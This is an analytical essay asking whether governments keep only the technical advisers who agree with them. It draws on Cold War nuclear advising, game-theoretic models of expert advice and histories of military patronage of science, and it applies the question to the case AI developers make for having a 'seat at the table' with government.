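# Whether governments keep the technical advisers who serve their aims

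## What does the claim say, and what would count against it?

A technical adviser is a person, committee or company that a government consults for specialist knowledge. Officials seek advice on subjects such as weapons, medicines, climate and computing because they must decide matters they aren't trained to judge. Some historians and critics doubt that this brings independent judgement into government. They argue that governments give lasting access only to experts whose advice serves the government's existing aims. On that view, a long career as an adviser is a sign of agreement with the government, and is little evidence of whether the adviser ever changed a decision.

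Much of the argument concerns American nuclear scientists after 1945. They had built the atomic bomb, the government still needed them, and many came to want limits on nuclear weapons.

### The postwar American system

In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which moved nuclear work from the Army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission ran both the military and the peaceful side of the technology. Civilian control had limits, because the Act required the Commission to have a Division of Military Application headed by a member of the armed forces (Atomic Archive, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1946).

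The Act also gave the Commission a General Advisory Committee of nine outsiders, whom the President appointed. *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) quotes the law on the committee's job, which was to advise on "scientific and technical matters" relating to materials, production, and research and development. The report's nine signatories included the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist I. I. Rabi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The quoted mandate did not include advising on whether the country ought to have a given weapon.

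Members also needed a security clearance, an official finding that a person may see secret information. The Act required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of anyone the Commission employed, and the Commission then decided whether to give that person access. An adviser without a clearance could not read the papers the advice depended on. A government could therefore make an adviser ineffective by withdrawing the clearance, without responding to the advice.

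Money also tied scientists to the system. Outside scientists had long given part-time advice in the United States, but according to Brooks, in *Issues in High-Level Science Advising*, this advice became politically important only after the Second World War, when it grew along with federal spending on research outside government. By 1974 the political scientist Phillip Gianos, in *Scientists as Policy Advisers*, could treat it as a routine part of policy making. He added that the advisers differed from ordinary officials in that few made a career of it, they served intermittently, and they cared about the opinion of colleagues outside government.

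### Access, influence, means and ends

The patron is the government, or the part of it, that gives an adviser money, clearance, contracts or a hearing. For a weapons physicist at Los Alamos in 1950, the patron was the Atomic Energy Commission, which paid for the laboratory and controlled its secrets. Access is an adviser's ongoing opportunity to be heard by the officials who make decisions, including the clearances and contracts that make this possible. The law gave members of the General Advisory Committee access.

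Influence is harder to establish. Advisers have influence when the government does something it would not have done without their advice. The historian Sarah Bridger describes a possible example in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*. In the years after 1957, many elite physicists used their standing to press for arms control, an effort that by her account culminated in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The physicists had influence if the treaty would have failed or come later without them, but only access if President Kennedy would have signed the same treaty anyway.

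Advisers can have access to a government without influencing its decisions. *Science's Uncertain Authority in Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts an example from before the Iraq war of 2003. A CIA analyst held that aluminium tubes sought by Iraq were probably for a nuclear weapons programme. Scientists at the Department of Energy, probably the leading experts on the subject, disputed this at once. They could put their objection to the government, but the administration still used the CIA version in its case for war.

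Advice on means is about how to reach a goal the patron holds, such as producing more plutonium. Advice on ends is advice that the goal itself is wrong, and the General Advisory Committee came close to it in 1949 when it advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. People have disputed where the line between the two falls. At Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954, the Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, brought up John Ericsson, the engineer who designed ironclad warships in the American Civil War. According to Physics World's *What the movie Oppenheimer can teach today's politicians about scientific advice*, Robb was suggesting that Ericsson knew how to make boats and Oppenheimer knew how to make bombs, but only politicians and military leaders knew how to use them. That misrepresented Ericsson, who had advised the Secretary of the Navy on strategy, written to President Lincoln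 and testified before Congress.

Advisers who agree on the science may still have to make political judgements. Around 1960 the physicists Hans Bethe and Edward Teller disagreed over a treaty to end nuclear tests. Scientists agreed that a country could muffle a small underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Bethe thought the Soviet negotiators were sincere and the risk was worth taking, while Teller thought nobody could police the treaty. In *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1962), Herman Wolk concluded that the two men differed in political judgement. Wolk was a historian at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers and had a stake in the treaty, but he was right on this point. Most advice on a large question involves some political judgement, so a patron who dislikes the advice can nearly always complain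 that the adviser has gone beyond means and into ends.

### The claim and its three strengths

Laid out as an argument, the claim has four premises.

1. A government has aims before it asks for advice.
2. It controls access, through appointments, clearances and contracts.
3. It uses that control to keep advisers whose advice serves its aims, and to remove or pass over the others.
4. Advice that serves aims the government already has does not change what it does.

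The conclusion is that the advisers who last are the ones who agreed, and that their lasting is no evidence of influence.

Few people would dispute that governments have aims and control access. Whether they use that control to reward agreement, and how strictly, is a question of fact. The fourth premise is doubtful as it stands, because an adviser who shares the President's wish for a strong deterrent may still persuade him to choose a different missile. The adviser would then influence the means while agreeing on the ends.

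The claim has three versions. In the mildest, the advantage version, agreeing with policy helps an adviser stay. This would be false if opponents of policy lasted as long as supporters did. In the stricter requirement version, an adviser must agree in order to stay. A single adviser who openly opposed a settled aim for years, and whom the same patron went on consulting, would refute this as a strict rule, and a handful would make it a poor rule of thumb. In the no-effect version, advisers who stay have no effect of their own. Testing this takes evidence about decisions, because records of who stayed don't show whether their advice changed anything. One decision that would have gone otherwise without the advice counts against it.

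A government might keep a few dissenters for show and ignore them. The no-effect version of the claim would then be true of those dissenters, and the requirement version would be false. A government might also keep only supporters and let them redesign its whole programme, which would make the no-effect version false.

*Containing science*, a dissertation on American scientists who challenged nuclear weapons, describes something like the first of these possibilities and comes close to the strongest form of the claim. It says the government questioned the loyalty of some scientists who objected on moral grounds. When scientists objected on technical grounds, the government promoted pronuclear scientists with equally technical replies. On this account, scientific dissent was consistently defeated throughout the Cold War. Yet the dissertation also counts Bethe, George Kistiakowsky and Jerome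 Wiesner among those who worked inside the government to restrain the arms race. If that description is right, opponents of the arms race had access but lacked influence. Their careers would then support the no-effect version of the claim and cast doubt on the requirement version.

Bridger's account of the 1963 treaty supports the opposite view of advisers' influence. Other scholars take positions in between. Pielke and Klein (2009) reviewed the history of the President's science adviser and drew on interviews with six former advisers and one then in office. They concluded that the position was highly influential only briefly, just after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Even a brief period of influence contradicts the version of the claim in which advisers have no effect. Gianos cites the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky, who thought the power of the scientific elite was partly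 an illusion and partly a product of its time. But Gianos also relays the caution that nearly all policy decisions are marginal, so an adviser with a marginal effect may have about as much influence as anyone in government.

### The seat-at-the-table argument

Which of these versions is true matters for the seat-at-the-table argument about artificial intelligence. According to this argument, a group that worries about the dangers of powerful AI should build it anyway, because governments consult the companies that build it and listen less to outsiders. The group accepts that it is advancing a technology it considers dangerous, and expects better policy later in return. For that to work, governments must consult builders, keep consulting a builder that tells them what they do not want to hear, and sometimes act on what it tells them. If the requirement version is true, the group keeps its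 access only as long as its advice is welcome. If the no-effect version is true, the group gains nothing from its access even while it lasts. The advantage version weakens the argument less. Unwelcome advice would put the group's access at risk, so the group would have to save such advice for the occasions that matter most.

People make this argument more in conversation than in print, and some of its best-known wording comes from critics. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs a forum for discussion of AI risk. He worried that the plan of the AI company Anthropic came down to doing a lot of work on capabilities so that "we will have a seat at the table when AI gets really dangerous". A commenter on *Shutting down the Lightcone offices*, the post in which Habryka's group explained why it was closing a shared workspace, used the phrase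 for Anthropic's standing with other AI companies rather than with a government.

Anthropic is a safety-focused developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models and gives reducing their dangers as a reason for doing so. Its published case for building them rests mainly on grounds other than getting a hearing with officials. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives research as the reason, because some dangers may appear only in the largest models and some safety methods work only on them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who advises the company on risk, gave three ways it could have a good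 effect: making safety measures cheap enough for rivals to adopt, starting a competition to be seen as responsible, and informing the world about how its models behave. He did not include a hearing with officials among the three, though the public information might well reach them.

Anthropic's policy work is more directly relevant to the claim. On its *Policy* page, the company describes having a "front-row seat" to the technology and trying to give governments the best available evidence. A finding that governments drop unwelcome advisers would therefore weaken whatever part of the case for building AI depends on being heard in Washington, but not the part that depends on research. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models has made its influence in Washington a practical concern.

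### Whose aims, and known from what?

Suppose a historian wants to show that a president kept only scientists who favoured a larger arsenal, but his only evidence that the president wanted a larger arsenal is which scientists stayed. The reasoning is circular, so no adviser's career could count against the claim. If an opponent of a larger arsenal had stayed for ten years, the historian could conclude that the president secretly welcomed restraint.

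The Iraq case carries the same risk of circular reasoning. The administration may have chosen the CIA analyst over the Energy Department's scientists because it had already decided on war, but the evidence for that decision has to come from something other than the choice itself.

The remedy is to establish the government's aims from evidence that predates the advice and does not depend on who kept a job, such as a presidential directive, a budget request, an order for weapons, or minutes of a meeting. Sometimes this evidence will show that officials had not yet decided. An adviser who argued for one side at that stage was not opposing an aim, whatever the government decided later.

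A test of the claim must also name the office that held the aim. The 1946 Act divided authority over atomic weapons among several offices. A passage quoted in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, allowed the President to direct the Commission to deliver weapons or fissionable material to the armed forces. The Commission ran the programme day to day. A separate committee, which spoke for the War and Navy Departments, could object to the Commission's actions and take its objections to the heads of those departments. These offices could have different aims. A scientist who argued against a new bomber might frustrate the Air Force but please a president who was trying to hold down spending. A historian who wrote only that "the government" kept him could not tell whether he had survived as a dissenter or as an ally.

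### Counting the advisers who left

Even once we know a government's aims, a list of the advisers it kept proves very little. If 80 of its 100 advisers agree with policy and 20 oppose it, and it keeps half of each group for reasons unrelated to their opinions, it will have 40 who agree and 10 who oppose. Of the advisers it kept, 80% agree with policy, although the government selected nobody for agreement.

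Another 100 advisers might be split evenly between those who agree with the government and those who oppose it. If the government keeps 40 of the 50 who agree and only 10 of the 50 who oppose it, it is again left with 40 and 10.

| | Appointed | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection: agreed | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| No selection: opposed | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Heavy selection: agreed | 50 | 40 | 80% |
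| Heavy selection: opposed | 50 | 10 | 20% |

Nobody could tell these two governments apart by looking only at their remaining advisers. The difference between the retention rates of advisers who agreed and those who didn't is zero in one government and 60 percentage points in the other. The odds that a remaining adviser agrees equal the odds that an appointee agreed, multiplied by the ratio of the two retention rates. Here that is 4 × 1 for the government that did not select and 1 × 4 for the one that did. Calculating the ratio requires finding the people who left, who are usually harder to trace than those who stayed.

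Equal retention rates for supporters and opponents would not fully rule out favoritism, because a government may have selected for agreement when it appointed its advisers. Gianos points out that only a small number of scientists, out of a large potential pool, ever held positions that bore on policy. If officials appoint only people who agree with them, they have few opponents to remove later. Testing the claim therefore requires comparing appointments as well as retention, but there is less evidence on appointments because few records list the people officials considered and rejected.

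Small numbers also make the claim hard to test. If a committee of nine has three opponents and one leaves, the opponents' retention rate falls from 100% to 67%. That result can suggest a pattern but cannot establish one, so any conclusion depends heavily on the circumstances of each departure.

Individual careers fall into four groups, and each bears on the claim differently.

| | Kept access | Lost access |
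|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the patron's aim | Fits every version of the claim, and shows little taken alone | Shows how often advisers leave for other reasons |
| Opposed the patron's aim | Counts against the requirement version | Fits the advantage and requirement versions, if the opposition caused the loss |

The condition in the last cell matters because many scientists disliked government work and chose to leave it, as Gianos notes, and because terms of office ran out for supporters and opponents alike. A resignation in protest, a quiet failure to reappoint and a revoked clearance all end an adviser's access, but only a decision by the patron counts as selection under the claim. Some advisers lost one patron and kept another, so they need a separate entry for each.

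An adviser may also move from the bottom row to the top by changing what he says, or by falling silent, in order to stay. Someone who opposed a weapon in private, but helped to build it after the decision went against him, will look like a lifelong supporter in any record that begins after the decision. The entry should therefore be based on what the adviser said before the patron's wishes were clear, and should note any later change and its date.

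## Why would a government prefer advisers who agree with it?

A government may drop advisers who disagree with it because it dislikes objections. Economists and political scientists have found another motive, which applies even to a government that wants only accurate information. Officials who lack an adviser's training often can't tell an honest report from a slanted one, and the closer the adviser's goals are to their own, the less they have to worry about slant.

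### Advice that nobody can check

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An adviser knows a fact that the patron doesn't and sends the patron a message about it, and the patron then acts. Sending a false message is no harder for the adviser than sending a true one, and the patron can't check it. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of a president who must decide how much to spend on a military conflict, and an adviser who knows how serious the conflict is.

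Let t be the level of spending, on a scale from 0 to 1, that would suit the president best if he knew the facts. He knows only that every value of t is equally likely. He chooses a level y, and his loss is (y − t)², so large mistakes hurt him far more than small ones. The adviser agrees that a graver conflict calls for more money, but his loss is (y − t − b)², so he always wants to spend b more than t. The president knows b.

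The president can't rely on an exact report. Suppose b is 0.1 and t is 0.5. The adviser wants spending of 0.6, and could get it by reporting 0.6 if the president believed every report. The president might subtract 0.1 from every report, but an adviser who expected that would report 0.7. The adviser can adjust to any correction the president makes.

He can sometimes rely on a vaguer report. Suppose the adviser says only whether t is below or above some cutoff c. On hearing "below", the president knows that t lies between 0 and c, and he chooses the midpoint, c/2. On hearing "above", he chooses (1 + c)/2. The adviser will answer truthfully on both sides of the cutoff if he is indifferent between the two answers when t is exactly c. That happens when the spending he wants, c + b, lies halfway between the two amounts:

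c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3, and the president spends 0.15 if the adviser reports "below" and 0.65 if he reports "above". An adviser who sees that t is 0.25 would like spending of 0.35. He truthfully reports "below", because that leaves spending 0.20 lower than he wants, while reporting "above" would make it 0.30 higher than he wants.

*Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that the president's expected loss equals the variance that remains after he hears the message. If the fact is equally likely to lie anywhere in an interval of length L, the variance is L²/12. With no advice, the interval is the whole scale, which has length 1, so the expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083. With b = 0.1, the fact falls in the lower interval 30% of the time and in the upper one 70% of the time, so the expected loss is (0.3 × 0.3² + 0.7 × 0.7²)/12, or 0.031.

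The adviser can send more detailed messages only when b is smaller. Each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it, so three intervals fit on the scale only if b is below 1/12. At b = 0.25, the cutoff between two intervals falls to zero. When b is 0.25 or more, the president has no reason to believe anything the adviser says.

| Adviser's bias, b | Most that the adviser can credibly say | President's expected loss |
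|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact value of t | 0 |
| 0.05 | Below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | Below 0.3 or above 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | Below 0.1 or above 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing | 0.083 |

Most of this loss comes from distrust. If the president let an adviser with b = 0.1 set the budget, spending would always be 0.1 too high, and the loss would be 0.1², or 0.01, a third of what he loses by listening and then deciding for himself. But he can't credibly promise to follow the advice, because once he knew t he would want to spend less than the adviser asked. The adviser's expected loss is b² greater than the president's. Both would do better if the adviser had the president's aims.

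The pattern does not depend on squared losses or an even spread. Sobel and Crawford proved that credible messages take the form of intervals for a wide class of preferences. Their published proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, and the theorem stands. However, for every value of b there is also a stable outcome in which the adviser's words carry no information and the president ignores them, so an adviser who has access to the president and shares his aims may still have no influence.

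### The ally principle

In political science, the ally principle is the idea that a decision maker does best to rely on experts whose preferences are close to its own. Political scientists developed it mainly for delegation, in which the decision maker hands over the decision itself. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) traces it to several theorists, including Bendor and Meirowitz in *Spatial Models of Delegation* (2004). According to Jo, they found that the principle holds when the experts are fully informed and differ only in their preferences, but can fail when some are more capable than others or when their information is incomplete.

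In practice, candidates nearly always differ in ability. Suppose the president in the spending example can consult a friend who wants exactly what he wants, but who can tell only whether t is above or below 0.5. The president's expected loss is 0.021 with the friend's advice, 0.031 with advice from a perfectly informed expert with b = 0.1, and 0.016 with advice from one with b = 0.05. A sensible president would therefore accept a mild disagreement to get the better-informed expert, but would prefer the friend if the disagreement were larger.

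*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, a biased expert, or both at a cost. In the model, an adviser is honest as long as a lie would push the leader's decision further than he wants. A second adviser gives the leader more information, so each message influences her less, and a lie that would have pushed her too far becomes tempting. If the expert's bias is small, the leader consults both. If it is somewhat larger, she may drop the loyal adviser to keep the expert honest. She replaces the expert with the loyal adviser only when the expert's bias becomes too large.

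Jo gives another reason for choosing someone who disagrees. A president appoints the head of an agency, but the agency's permanent staff draft its policies, and overruling them takes some effort. Put the president's preferred policy at 0 and the staff's at 5, and suppose the head overrules them only when their draft is more than 2 away from what he wants. The staff will submit a draft exactly 2 away from his position, in their direction. A head who agreed with the president would end up with a policy of 2, while a head who wanted −2 would end up with 0, so the president should appoint the second. An appointee who looks more extreme than the president may therefore have been chosen to offset the staff.

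Tests of the ally principle have given mixed results. Researchers have no good measure of what agencies want, so most have asked whether legislatures delegate more when one party controls both the legislature and the executive. Jo's review includes a study of major acts of Congress that found more delegation under single-party control, and a study of state welfare programmes from 1935 to 1996 that found no connection. Both studies are about delegating decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about whose advice governments listen to.

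### Conformity, fear and help

Advisers may also agree with a government for reasons that have little to do with whether it can believe what they say. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) attributes such agreement to the way bosses judge work. An employer who can't measure the quality of a report may compare its conclusion with his own opinion. The employee then gains by guessing that opinion and moving towards it. An analyst whose evidence suggests 40 enemy missiles, and who thinks his boss expects 80, has a reason to report something in between. The argument depends on the boss judging the report subjectively. If he could later count the missiles and reward accuracy, the analyst would have no reason to change the figure.

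Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up performance pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. Their answer probably helps governments less than firms, because an outside adviser's main reward is often reappointment, which officials can grant or withhold without recording why. Advisers who wanted to be reappointed would censor themselves and agree with the government even if it had chosen them at random. The historical record also has to be checked for this self-censorship.

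An adviser can distort his advice even when he and the patron want nearly the same thing. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, consider an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a patron who may decide to fund none. The adviser shares the patron's preferences, except that he gives no weight to what the patron gains by declining them all. He sometimes recommends the project that looks better to the patron, even when both would be better off with another. This result depends on the patron's power to fund nothing. A scientist who fears that officials will do so has a reason to bring them the idea they already find plausible.

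*Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) explains why some rulers prefer loyal mediocrities. A capable minister is better at judging which plotters are likely to succeed, so he is more dangerous to a ruler he might betray. Threats can't fully deter him, because the ruler has to survive the plot to punish him. Weak rulers therefore give up competence to get loyalty. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), a later article by one of the two, calls this a "toy model", good for a rough idea but poor for precise forecasts.

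The argument depends on the adviser being able to help bring the ruler down, and few scientific advisers in a democracy come close to having that power. They can embarrass a president by leaking a document or resigning in public, but they can't overthrow him. In an earlier version of the paper, Egorov and Sonin offered their theory as one explanation for why democracies generally have more talented people in government. Their work therefore supports the claim about lasting access most strongly in dictatorships, and gives only weak grounds for expecting an American president to fear a skilled physicist.

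In all these accounts the patron chooses the adviser, or the adviser adjusts to the patron. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, instead ask whom a lobbyist would choose to help. They treat lobbying as a grant of policy information, political intelligence and labour to selected legislators. Because time and staff are scarce, a legislator who already favours a bill may be unable to draft it, answer objections and find votes without help. The lobbyist supplies the missing work, and gains more by doing so for an ally than by arguing with an opponent. Ellis and Groll, in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, later added that policymakers also act to attract such help, and that lobbyists have limited resources too.

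If technical advisers behave in the same way, officials will have friendly experts around them even if they never turn a critic away. That would weaken the premise that governments use access to reward agreement. It would also weaken the no-effect version of the claim, because a friendly expert who supplies the analysis for a bill that would otherwise have died changes what the government does without changing anyone's mind.

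### Reasons to listen to the other side

The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a president who consults only people who share his leanings may still learn from them. For example, a president might think there is an 85% chance that a new weapon is worth building, and plan to build it unless that chance falls below 50%. A neutral adviser judges weapons correctly 80% of the time. If this adviser opposes the weapon, the chance falls to 59%, and the president still builds it. A hawkish adviser endorses 95% of good weapons and 60% of bad ones. If the hawk opposes the weapon, the chance falls to 41%, and the president cancels it.

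The neutral adviser is much better at spotting bad weapons, but only the hawk can change the decision. A dove who rejects 95% of bad weapons and 60% of good ones would have the least effect, because his opposition would lower the chance that the weapon is good only to 78%. Myers (1998) applies the idea in *When biased advice is a good thing* to foreign policy, where an unexpected warning from a biased adviser can save a leader from a mistake the public would hold him accountable for.

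Calvert's argument gives a president who leans towards building a weapon good reason to hear mostly from hawks, a practice Calvert calls "selective exposure". It also means that an adviser's agreement with the patron is poor evidence that the adviser had no influence, since his value lies in the rare occasions when he objects. The argument depends on the patron knowing which way the adviser leans, and on the adviser giving his honest, if slanted, opinion. A hawk's opposition would mean much less if he had a private motive for stopping that particular weapon.

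Advisers often have to search for the facts, which gives a patron a reason to pay for disagreement. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, assume that evidence takes effort to find, that an adviser can hide it but can't forge it, and that the patron can reward advisers only according to the decision it makes. Suppose one adviser has to look for evidence both for and against a weapon. If he finds some on each side, the two may cancel out and lead to the same decision as if he had found nothing, so the patron can't reward him for the work. With two advocates, one for each side, each searches hard because he gains when the decision goes his way. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension, finds that partisans also cost less to hire than impartial experts.

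Differences of belief can have a similar use. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) study an adviser who shares a leader's goal but disagrees about how to reach it. Suppose the right policy is worth 1 to both, the wrong one is worth nothing, and the effort of finding out which is right reduces the adviser's payoff by 0.2. If a leader who is 90% sure of a policy appoints someone equally sure, that adviser would gain only 0.1 from investigating, so he doesn't. An adviser who is 60% sure would gain 0.4, so he investigates and finds the right policy. In their fuller model, where the adviser also decides which possibilities to look into, the best choice is someone who leans the same way as the leader but less strongly.

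Ball and Gao (2023) reach a related conclusion about advisers whose aims differ from the patron's. A patron can make an adviser gather information by forbidding the option the adviser would choose without it. If their aims are identical, that option is also the patron's favourite, so forbidding it is a large sacrifice. The patron gives up less when their aims differ slightly. Under certain conditions on how difficult it is to gather information, the patron therefore does better with a slightly biased adviser than with an unbiased one. Neither paper gives a patron any reason to hire an outright opponent.

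The result most favourable to opponents concerns evidence that the patron can check. As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, Sobel and Crawford studied advisers who could say anything, while Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers of 1981, studied advisers who could withhold information but could not lie. Suppose tests give a missile a reliability score from 1 to 10, and an adviser who wants it built holds the certified result. If the score is 10, he will show it. An official who sees no result can therefore assume that the score is 9 or less, which gives an adviser with a 9 a reason to show his. The same reasoning applies to each lower score in turn, so advisers show every score above 1, and an official who sees no result can infer that the score is 1.

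The official can learn the truth even if he shares none of the adviser's aims, provided he knows that a result exists, knows which way the adviser would like to slant it, and can read it. If the adviser can plausibly say that nobody ran the test, silence proves nothing. Milgrom's survey, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009), deals with sellers and buyers, and buyers usually want the facts. Governments want them less reliably, as the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes suggests. An official who wants an expert mainly to help persuade a legislature or the public may have no use for a well-supported objection.

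### Disputes about means and disputes about ends

In Sobel and Crawford's model, b measures how far an adviser's aims differ from the patron's. Ilinov and colleagues study disagreement about means instead. A patron benefits from some disagreement about means, but it loses when an adviser's aims are very different from its own, unless it can check what the adviser says.

The two kinds of dispute also differ when an adviser knows about several things. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller only wants a sale, so the buyer can't believe general praise. But the seller doesn't care which good the buyer takes, so he can truthfully say which is better. That raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both of them gain. Similarly, officials can't trust a laboratory director who always wants more money on how much to spend, but they can believe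 him about which of two equally expensive projects is more promising. A physicist who opposes a bomb may also be believable about which of two designs would work, provided he doesn't expect his answer to affect whether the country builds one.

### What the models predict

These theories imply different things about the careers of real advisers, and a historian can look for the differences.

1. Dissenters should last longer on questions where officials can check the answer. An opponent of a test ban might keep his hearing on how far away instruments can detect an explosion, and lose it on whether the other side intends to cheat. If only closeness of aims mattered, the subject would make no difference.

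2. Dissenters should last longer when few people have their skills, and become easier to remove as the government trains or hires substitutes. Egorov and Sonin's theory implies the reverse for an insecure ruler, who has more to fear from an able critic than from a dull one.

3. An adviser should be able to dispute means for years and still keep his place, while open opposition to the goal itself should put it at risk. If officials punished both equally, vanity or a general demand for loyalty would be a better explanation than the wish for credible information.

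4. If patrons select for closeness of aims, departures should bunch after a change of leader or policy, because an adviser with unchanged opinions may suddenly be far from the new patron. If Prendergast's account is the better one, the same people should stay and their advice should change.

5. If advisers choose whom to help, as Hall and Deardorff's lobbyists do, critics should drift towards friendlier offices of their own accord, and dismissals should be rare.

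6. On Calvert's argument, an ally's unexpected objection should sometimes reverse a decision. On the no-effect version of the claim it never should. Repeated objections from a known opponent should change little on either view.

7. Where a patron keeps opposed advocates in order to get evidence, a dissenter's place should depend on there being a rival on the other side, and should become less secure once the patron has made its decision and needs no more evidence.

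If these predictions are right, dissent is safest when officials can check the adviser's claims, when the adviser's skill is scarce, and when the dispute is about means rather than ends. These conditions often occur together, so it is hard to tell which one protected a particular adviser. Questions about means tend to be easier to check than questions about ends, and a government's scarcest experts often work on its most technical problems. The theories are easiest to separate in cases where only some of these conditions hold, such as when an expert with almost no substitutes tells the government that its goal is wrong.

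## Does patronage choose the advisers, or change what they say?

Suppose a government asks a committee of ten oceanographers whether it may dump nuclear waste on the seabed, and four of them object. Five years later, only one of the ten members objects. The government may have replaced the objectors with people who favour dumping, which is selection. The same people may instead have stayed and toned down their reports to keep their seats, which is adaptation, as in Prendergast's model of yes men. Or the government may have spent those years paying oceanographers to map currents and sediment, while nobody paid for studies of the animals on the seabed. The committee could then say where the waste would settle but not what it would harm, and the objectors would have no evidence for their objections. Funding would have set the agenda by determining which questions the experts could answer.

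Historians can use membership lists and private papers to distinguish selection from adaptation. If supporters replaced two of three objectors and the third stayed but fell silent, selection accounts for two-thirds of the change and adaptation for the rest. A historian needs the silent member's letters, diary or early drafts to identify him. Agenda-setting may leave no sign in either kind of record, because advisers can honestly report everything they know but know only what somebody paid them to find out. To detect it, a historian has to compare fields with different patrons, or the same field before and after its patron lost interest.

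### Forman and Kevles on American physics

Historians have argued most about agenda-setting in physics. In a 1987 article on quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser, Paul Forman argued that military money had turned American physics towards the armed forces' needs, while physicists went on believing that they chose their own problems. Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War* (1995) quotes his verdict that they enjoyed only "the illusion of autonomy". Forman's best-known evidence is that the military supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Kaiser (2020) still shows these figures to students in the MIT lecture course *Physics in the 20th Century*. Shares that high almost certainly count the civilian Atomic Energy Commission as military.

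In *Cold war and hot physics*, Daniel Kevles agreed that defence-related agencies, including the Commission, were the main patrons of civilian science from 1945 to 1957, but he disagreed about the effect of their funding. Physics flourished in branches with direct military uses, such as microelectronics, but also in high-energy particle physics, which studies the smallest constituents of matter. Kevles saw this as a diversification of the field. According to Wang, he held that most physicists welcomed it and were not at all unhappy about contributing to national security, especially once the Korean War had begun.

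Forman therefore relies on the source of the money and the direction of the work, and Kevles on the growth and breadth of the field. The source of the money doesn't show what kind of research it paid for. Physics Today's *Cold war science* reports that half of the research money from the Office of Naval Research, the Navy's science agency, went to nonmilitary work, mostly at universities. But the same article describes how the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise to the field of nonlinear optics. A physicist could choose all of his own problems within that field, even though it existed because of the Pentagon.

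The physicists' contentment is weak evidence against Forman, since people who have adapted to a patron may also be contented. But to say that money distorted physics, Forman needs to know what physics would have looked like without it, and he can't learn that from budget figures.

Wang tested both views on one project, the two-mile electron accelerator at Stanford. In 1957 Stanford's physicists asked three federal agencies for the machine, at an estimated cost of $78 million. In their proposal, they justified it almost entirely by its value to high-energy physics. Officials and their scientific advisers made most of the Cold War arguments, presenting the accelerator as a way to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. Congress approved the project in 1961, when the estimate had reached $114 million. The physicists had wanted the machine before the government did, and they got it without giving it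 a military purpose. Wang concluded that his limited evidence favoured Kevles, who described the relationship as one of "mutual dependence".

The same episode suggests how research money could affect advice. Wang found that Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy backed the accelerator partly to reward their science advisers for help with the arms race and arms control. Lewis Strauss and John McCone, successive chairmen of the Atomic Energy Commission, distrusted it because they disliked its supporters' views on defence. A physicist who advised on weapons while waiting for a laboratory therefore had a reason to be careful about what he said. Yet the accelerator survived even though the President's science committee had angered Strauss by supporting a ban on nuclear tests. It probably helped that the decision involved several agencies, Congress and two presidents, so no single office could use the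 money to discipline the scientists.

### When a field has one patron

Oceanographers had less freedom. The Navy paid them to study currents, underwater sound and the shape of the deep-sea floor, all of which mattered to submarine warfare. *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage* (2022), a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Naomi Oreskes, notes that the Office of Naval Research was the field's only patron in the United States for several decades.

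The effects became visible when the Cold War ended and funding declined. Oceanographers proposed to measure ocean warming by sending large pulses of sound through the water and timing their arrival, because temperature affects the speed of sound in water. Marine biologists and members of the public objected that the noise might harm marine mammals. The oceanographers were surprised and had no credible evidence with which to respond. Oreskes argues that the Navy had encouraged them for decades to concentrate on the physics of the ocean, which left them with weak ties to biologists. She calls such gaps "domains of ignorance". The Navy produced them without having to dismiss anyone or ask anyone to lie.

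Oreskes also gives a reason to distrust scientists' own accounts of their independence. The deep-sea vehicle Alvin is famous for its part in the discovery of life around hot springs on the ocean floor, but it spent its first three years on strategic missions. Most later accounts leave those years out, including those of scientists whom Oreskes interviewed. She thinks they preferred to remember a project driven by curiosity. Among themselves, scientists joked about "bluewashing" their proposals, which meant exaggerating their value to the Navy. This was a way of adapting to their patron, but it changed only what they told the Navy about their work.

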